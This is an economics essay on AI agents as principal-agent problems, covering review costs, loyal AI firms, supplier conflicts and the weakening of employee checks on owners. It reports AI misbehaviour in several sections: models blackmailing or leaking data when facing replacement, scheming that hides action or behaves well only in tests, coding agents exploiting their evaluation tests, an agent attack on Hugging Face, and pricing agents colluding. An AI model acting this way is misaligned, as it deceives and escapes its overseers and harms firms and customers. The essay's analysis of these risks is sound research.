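All of this depends on the agent valuing the firm's profit. If it valued only the score, wages and prices could not restrain it. The worst outcome also requires firms to keep using agents that divert 87 per cent of their capacity. Firms in the model must do so because they cannot produce anything without AI, but real firms might switch the agents off. A disaster would also not encourage diversion if it reduced the agents' scores in the same proportion as profits.

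Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values of these quantities. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their pessimistic answers allow for much larger losses. AI models' opinions are weak evidence of how AI agents behave, and the paper presents this part as exploratory.

Hanson had told his critics to offer concrete models if they believed more intelligent agents would cause large agency problems. This model produces very large losses, but they come from the harm agents do to other firms. The losses would be just as large if the agents were no more intelligent than people.

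### AI agents that work for other AI agents

The owner's AI agent might hand parts of its job to other agents, with one comparing suppliers and another setting prices. Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such systems as principal-agent problems. The supervising agent does not see everything the others have read and done, partly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Reviewing all their work would also defeat the purpose of delegating.

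Rauba and colleagues apply the same reasoning to scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that conflict with its principal's. A system that secretly misbehaves while doing its job is a case of hidden action. One that behaves well in tests so that people will deploy it is a case of hidden information, like a job applicant who conceals a bad record. This comparison treats deployment as the signing of a contract, although the researchers accept that "contract" is not well defined here.

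There is a good case that AI agents know things that their supervisors do not. The evidence that the two have conflicting goals is weaker, since much of it comes from simulations that put models under pressure. For example, when models learned that they faced replacement, some resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential information. These results show that such conflicts can arise, but not how common they are in ordinary work.

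Rauba and colleagues also expect economic theory to describe AI agents better than it describes people, because developers train them to optimise an objective. But a system does not necessarily keep pursuing that objective. Rauba and colleagues themselves say that models have developed goals that nobody gave them.

A group of AI agents with no conflict of interest can still fail, as a firm full of loyal people can, for instance when one agent leaves something important out of a summary. Incentives would not fix that. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to adapt reputation scores and tournaments to AI agents, but these work only if the agents value what they could win or lose. They also propose audits, which work regardless of what an agent values because whoever runs the system can replace a faulty one.

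### When AI agents go wrong

Pinter cites the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a case of one firm's agents harming another firm. The paper also cites experiments in which coding agents exploited the tests meant to evaluate them, behaviour that resembles the unauthorised task in the model. One attack and some experiments are too little evidence to show how often agents do such things.

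Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is discouraging, but the tests did reveal the problem before release. OpenAI could also hold back every copy of the model with one decision, whereas an employer who turns away one dishonest applicant still has to worry about the next. The tests may still have missed other faults, in this model or in earlier ones.

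The developer may instead try to correct the fault. If the correction works, the developer can include it in every copy of the model, which no employer can do with staff. But developers can correct only the failures they know about, and a failure that has become less common can still do a lot of damage when thousands of copies are running.

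## Whether AI will reduce the cost of distrust

If developers could make AI agents reliably loyal, firms would save much of what they now spend on managing people. Until they can, someone has to check the agents' work, which uses up part of the saving. Loyalty to one person can also harm others, since the company that supplies an agent, the manager who uses it and the firm's shareholders may all want different things.

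### A firm staffed by loyal AI

The computer scientist Wei Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that the savings would be large. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Dai considered a firm whose workers are all AI systems that want what its chief executive wants. Firms often gain from size, but people become harder to coordinate as their number grows, which eventually stops a firm from expanding. Dai thought most of this difficulty comes from people wanting different things. Loyal AI workers would tell each other the truth and would not need audits, so the firm could grow much larger.

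One gain Dai had in mind comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company makes all the cloth for winter coats and another makes all the coats. The cloth for a coat costs 20 to make, sewing it costs nothing, and the number of coats people buy is 100 minus the price. Each company sets the price that maximizes its profit.

| | Price of cloth | Price of a coat | Coats sold | Combined profit |
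|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 |
| One company | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

The merged company charges itself only what the cloth costs, so it earns 400 more and its customers pay less. If the larger firm would cost an extra 500 to manage, the two companies are better off separate. If loyal AI workers cut that extra cost to 100, the merger is worthwhile, provided competition law allows it. Dai saw no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI system should not run the whole economy.

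Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that large firms also have costs that do not come from conflicting interests. He had shared the goals of the large companies he worked for, but their plans were too big and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone could be very expensive even if all the workers were loyal.

Dai answered that a firm with loyal staff could let each division run itself like a separate company. The chief executive would step in only when the divisions could gain by coordinating, an idea Dai took from Robin Hanson. Shah later said he was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had also written that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

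Williamson's model of hierarchies gives an idea of how much their disagreement matters. In the earlier example, 66 per cent of the owner's intentions survived four levels of staff. If misunderstandings caused half of the loss at each level, perfect loyalty would raise this to 81 per cent, and the other 19 per cent would still be lost to misunderstandings.

AI could also reduce the misunderstandings. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, while people can only talk and read so fast. They also think developers could in principle design agents that never shirk, though nobody can yet be sure what an agent is pursuing. Not every firm staffed by AI would be like Dai's, though. Shah noted that a firm using a separate AI service for each task would probably have principal-agent problems between the services.

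### Knowledge that used to be local

AI may also save money by giving the owner information that only her manager used to have, such as whether forty coats was the right number to order. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all such knowledge, so the people on the spot should make the decisions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens his case because it can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can use, and can process far more data than any person.

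Their model builds on the theory that ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. A chain has *N* shops, and head office can keep track of *K* of them. A manager's investment in his shop is worth *λ* times as much if head office coordinates it with the others. He could get a share *a* of the uncoordinated value by himself, without head office. Central ownership is sure to be better if

*λ > (N/K)[1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)]*.

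If a company has ten shops, *a* = 0.1, and head office can keep track of only five, central ownership is better only if coordination makes investments more than 2.2 times as valuable. If AI lets head office keep track of all ten, an increase of about 12 per cent is enough. But this applies only if head office can obtain the local knowledge. If it can't, in the model it is better to leave the shops to their managers, who have more reason to invest in shops they own.

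Head offices were taking over local decisions long before current AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger, but retail chains also had other reasons to grow, so these figures are only weak evidence of what AI will do.

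Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. People may handle rare situations better than AI, which has little training data on them. The law may continue to require a human pilot or doctor, and a distant computer may respond too slowly when milliseconds matter.

AI also makes it cheaper to check on the people who remain. In the earlier example, an auditor checked 50 of 1,000 invoices, so only a penalty of over 2,000 would deter a manager from stealing 100. If software checks every invoice and flags 80 per cent of the false ones, a penalty of just over 125 is enough, so the fear of losing his job may deter him. If the software also flags 2 per cent of honest invoices, someone has to look into about 20 false alarms. As with trip recorders in trucks, part of the firm's saving may come from paying workers a smaller rent.

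### The cost of checking AI

Suppose a task costs 100 to do and 20 to review. AI reduces the cost of doing it to 10, but a person still has to review the result.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | 100 | 10 |
| Reviewing it | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 30 |
| Review as a share of the total | 17% | 67% |

Review is now two-thirds of the cost of each task, although the firm spends no more on it than before. This share can therefore rise without people trusting AI less than they trusted each other. If lower costs lead the firm to take on more tasks, its total spending on review will rise. Three times as many tasks would cost 90, including 60 for review.

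#### A company that doubled its output of code

Something similar happened at a software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025: to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI.

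The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. This table uses the study's percentages to show what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to produce.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
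| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but about nine times as many changes went through without any person looking at them. AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to completion than similar changes written by the same developer.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain in a few years.

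The company encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues think most companies would gain less. Developers also chose when to start using AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46 per cent in output per developer to AI. Spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request.

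Only part of what the company spends on review is agency cost. Reviewers also catch honest mistakes and learn how the program works.

#### Whether people need to review everything

Software developers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some think human review is the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, while others think people must stay involved and accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

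People can spend less on review by letting AI do several steps in a row and checking only the final result, as in a model by Mert Demirer and others that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe. If each check costs 20, handing over five steps together cuts the cost of review from 100 to 20. This works only if the AI is very reliable. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it will get all five right only 77 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 95 per cent.

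Firms may also review too little because other people bear part of the cost of mistakes. This is one of the main concerns of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), a theoretical paper that predicts AI will keep getting cheaper while human time limits how much anyone can check. Suppose one task in ten has a fault that does 300 of damage, and reviewing a task costs 20 and catches any fault. Review prevents an average loss of 30 per task, so it is worth doing. But if customers bear half of the damage, review saves the firm only 15, so the firm skips it. Making the firm fully liable would lead it to spend more on review, and the firm and its customers together would be better off by 10 per task.

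Checking an agent's work sometimes costs little, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. It costs much more where results take years to appear, as in corporate strategy. Catalini and colleagues warn that in such cases an AI agent can do well on short-term measures while its failure stays hidden.

They also warn against relying on AI to check AI, because the two may share the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, and a second system cannot recognise half of them but catches 80 per cent of the rest. It catches 40 and misses 60. A manager who believed that it caught 80 per cent of all mistakes would conclude from the 40 that only 10 had got through, so the firm would be paying for checks that made it overconfident.

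Good human reviewers may also become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, and firms now give much of the simpler work to AI. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other workers. Better training, including practice on simulated problems, could make up for some of the lost experience.

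#### Spending by AI developers

AI developers are also spending more on keeping their own systems under control. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. At a guessed cost of $500,000 per engineer, that is $75 million a year. Much of their work would be needed even if AI agents were perfectly loyal, because security also keeps out human attackers and reliability includes preventing ordinary breakdowns.

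In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. Legal audit requirements, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, would add fees like those public companies already pay. Developers may also choose the evaluators and auditors they pay, which was the weakness of pollution audits in Gujarat.

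### Whom the AI serves

An AI agent can serve its supplier's interests without serving its user's. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that the usual ways suppliers charge create conflicts of interest. A supplier gains from a wordy system if it charges for each piece of text the system processes, and from a system that does less work if it charges a fixed subscription.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's example of the second problem is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its performance on complex tasks got worse after Anthropic let the model decide how long to think and set its default level of effort to medium. Anthropic wanted the agent to be faster and use less computing power. They note that the changes also increased Anthropic's profit, though this doesn't prove that profit was the reason for them.

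A supplier may also pass a request to a cheaper model without the user knowing. Suppose a user pays 10 per task. The best model's answer is worth 30 to her and costs the supplier 5, while a cheaper model's answer is worth 20 and costs 1. The supplier saves 4 by using the cheaper model, and the user loses 10.

She could offer to pay only for good answers. If an evaluator approves 80 per cent of the best model's answers and 50 per cent of the cheaper model's, the payment has to be at least 4/0.3, or about 13.3, to make the best model worth using.

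| | User's average gain | Supplier's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, cheaper model | 10 | 9 |
| Payment for approved answers, best model | 19.3, less the cost of evaluation | 5.7 |

The supplier earns less under the new contract, so it will agree only if the user has enough bargaining power or if competitors offer similar terms. The user also has to pay for the evaluation. In an experiment by Eden Saig and others that Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe, the best contract treated length as a rough sign of quality and saved money by evaluating only short answers. It left the user 14 per cent better off than the best contract that didn't adapt in this way. The models in the experiment are now old, and a supplier that knew the rule might learn to write longer answers.

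An agent can also serve both its supplier and its user at the expense of others. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in the laboratory and in real markets. If a supplier sold agents that do this well to several competing shops on the same street, the owners would be pleased with their agents, but their customers would pay more.

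### An owner who no longer needs willing employees

Dai's AI workers are loyal to the chief executive, who is an agent of the shareholders. Replacing the staff with AI does not make him more loyal, and it removes some of the people who might have stopped him from cheating. Tips from employees exposed more than a fifth of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 report.

Suppose an owner wants to do something illegal that needs the help of 50 employees, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along with it is about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and she needs only three people, the chance is 86 per cent, and if she needs no human staff, she doesn't have to persuade anyone. Real employees influence each other and often obey bad orders, so these figures probably exaggerate how much protection a large staff provides.

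In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same property as an advantage for an AI system. A system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe, so it could more easily pursue secret goals for a long time. Its owner could use this secrecy to protect trade secrets or to hide a crime.

Employees can also bargain over ordinary matters such as pay and safety, because the firm needs them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect that as AI centralises decisions, people will lose bargaining power and have less reason to invest in their skills. They also think large firms could gain political influence through lobbying and through their AI systems' effect on what people read.

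Developers could preserve part of the check by building AI agents that refuse illegal orders or report them. These agents would not always do what the owner wants, so she would lose some of the saving that Dai described. They might also refuse lawful orders by mistake. Whether building such agents is worthwhile depends on how many owners would misuse complete obedience and how much harm they would do, much as the value of a purchasing rule depends on how many purchases would be abusive.

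The same problem is more serious when the owner is a government. Dai thought that some countries might put their whole economy under one AI system loyal to a ruler or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused. Shah worried more about governments that their people no longer control than about companies, whose power is limited by existing institutions. He doubted that economic competition alone would force countries to centralise, since a less efficient country does not disappear. Dai replied that countries also compete for military power and prestige, and that those that fell behind would have little say in the future. But he acknowledged that many intellectuals had once wrongly expected central planning to outperform markets, and that their mistake was a warning about using theory to predict the future.
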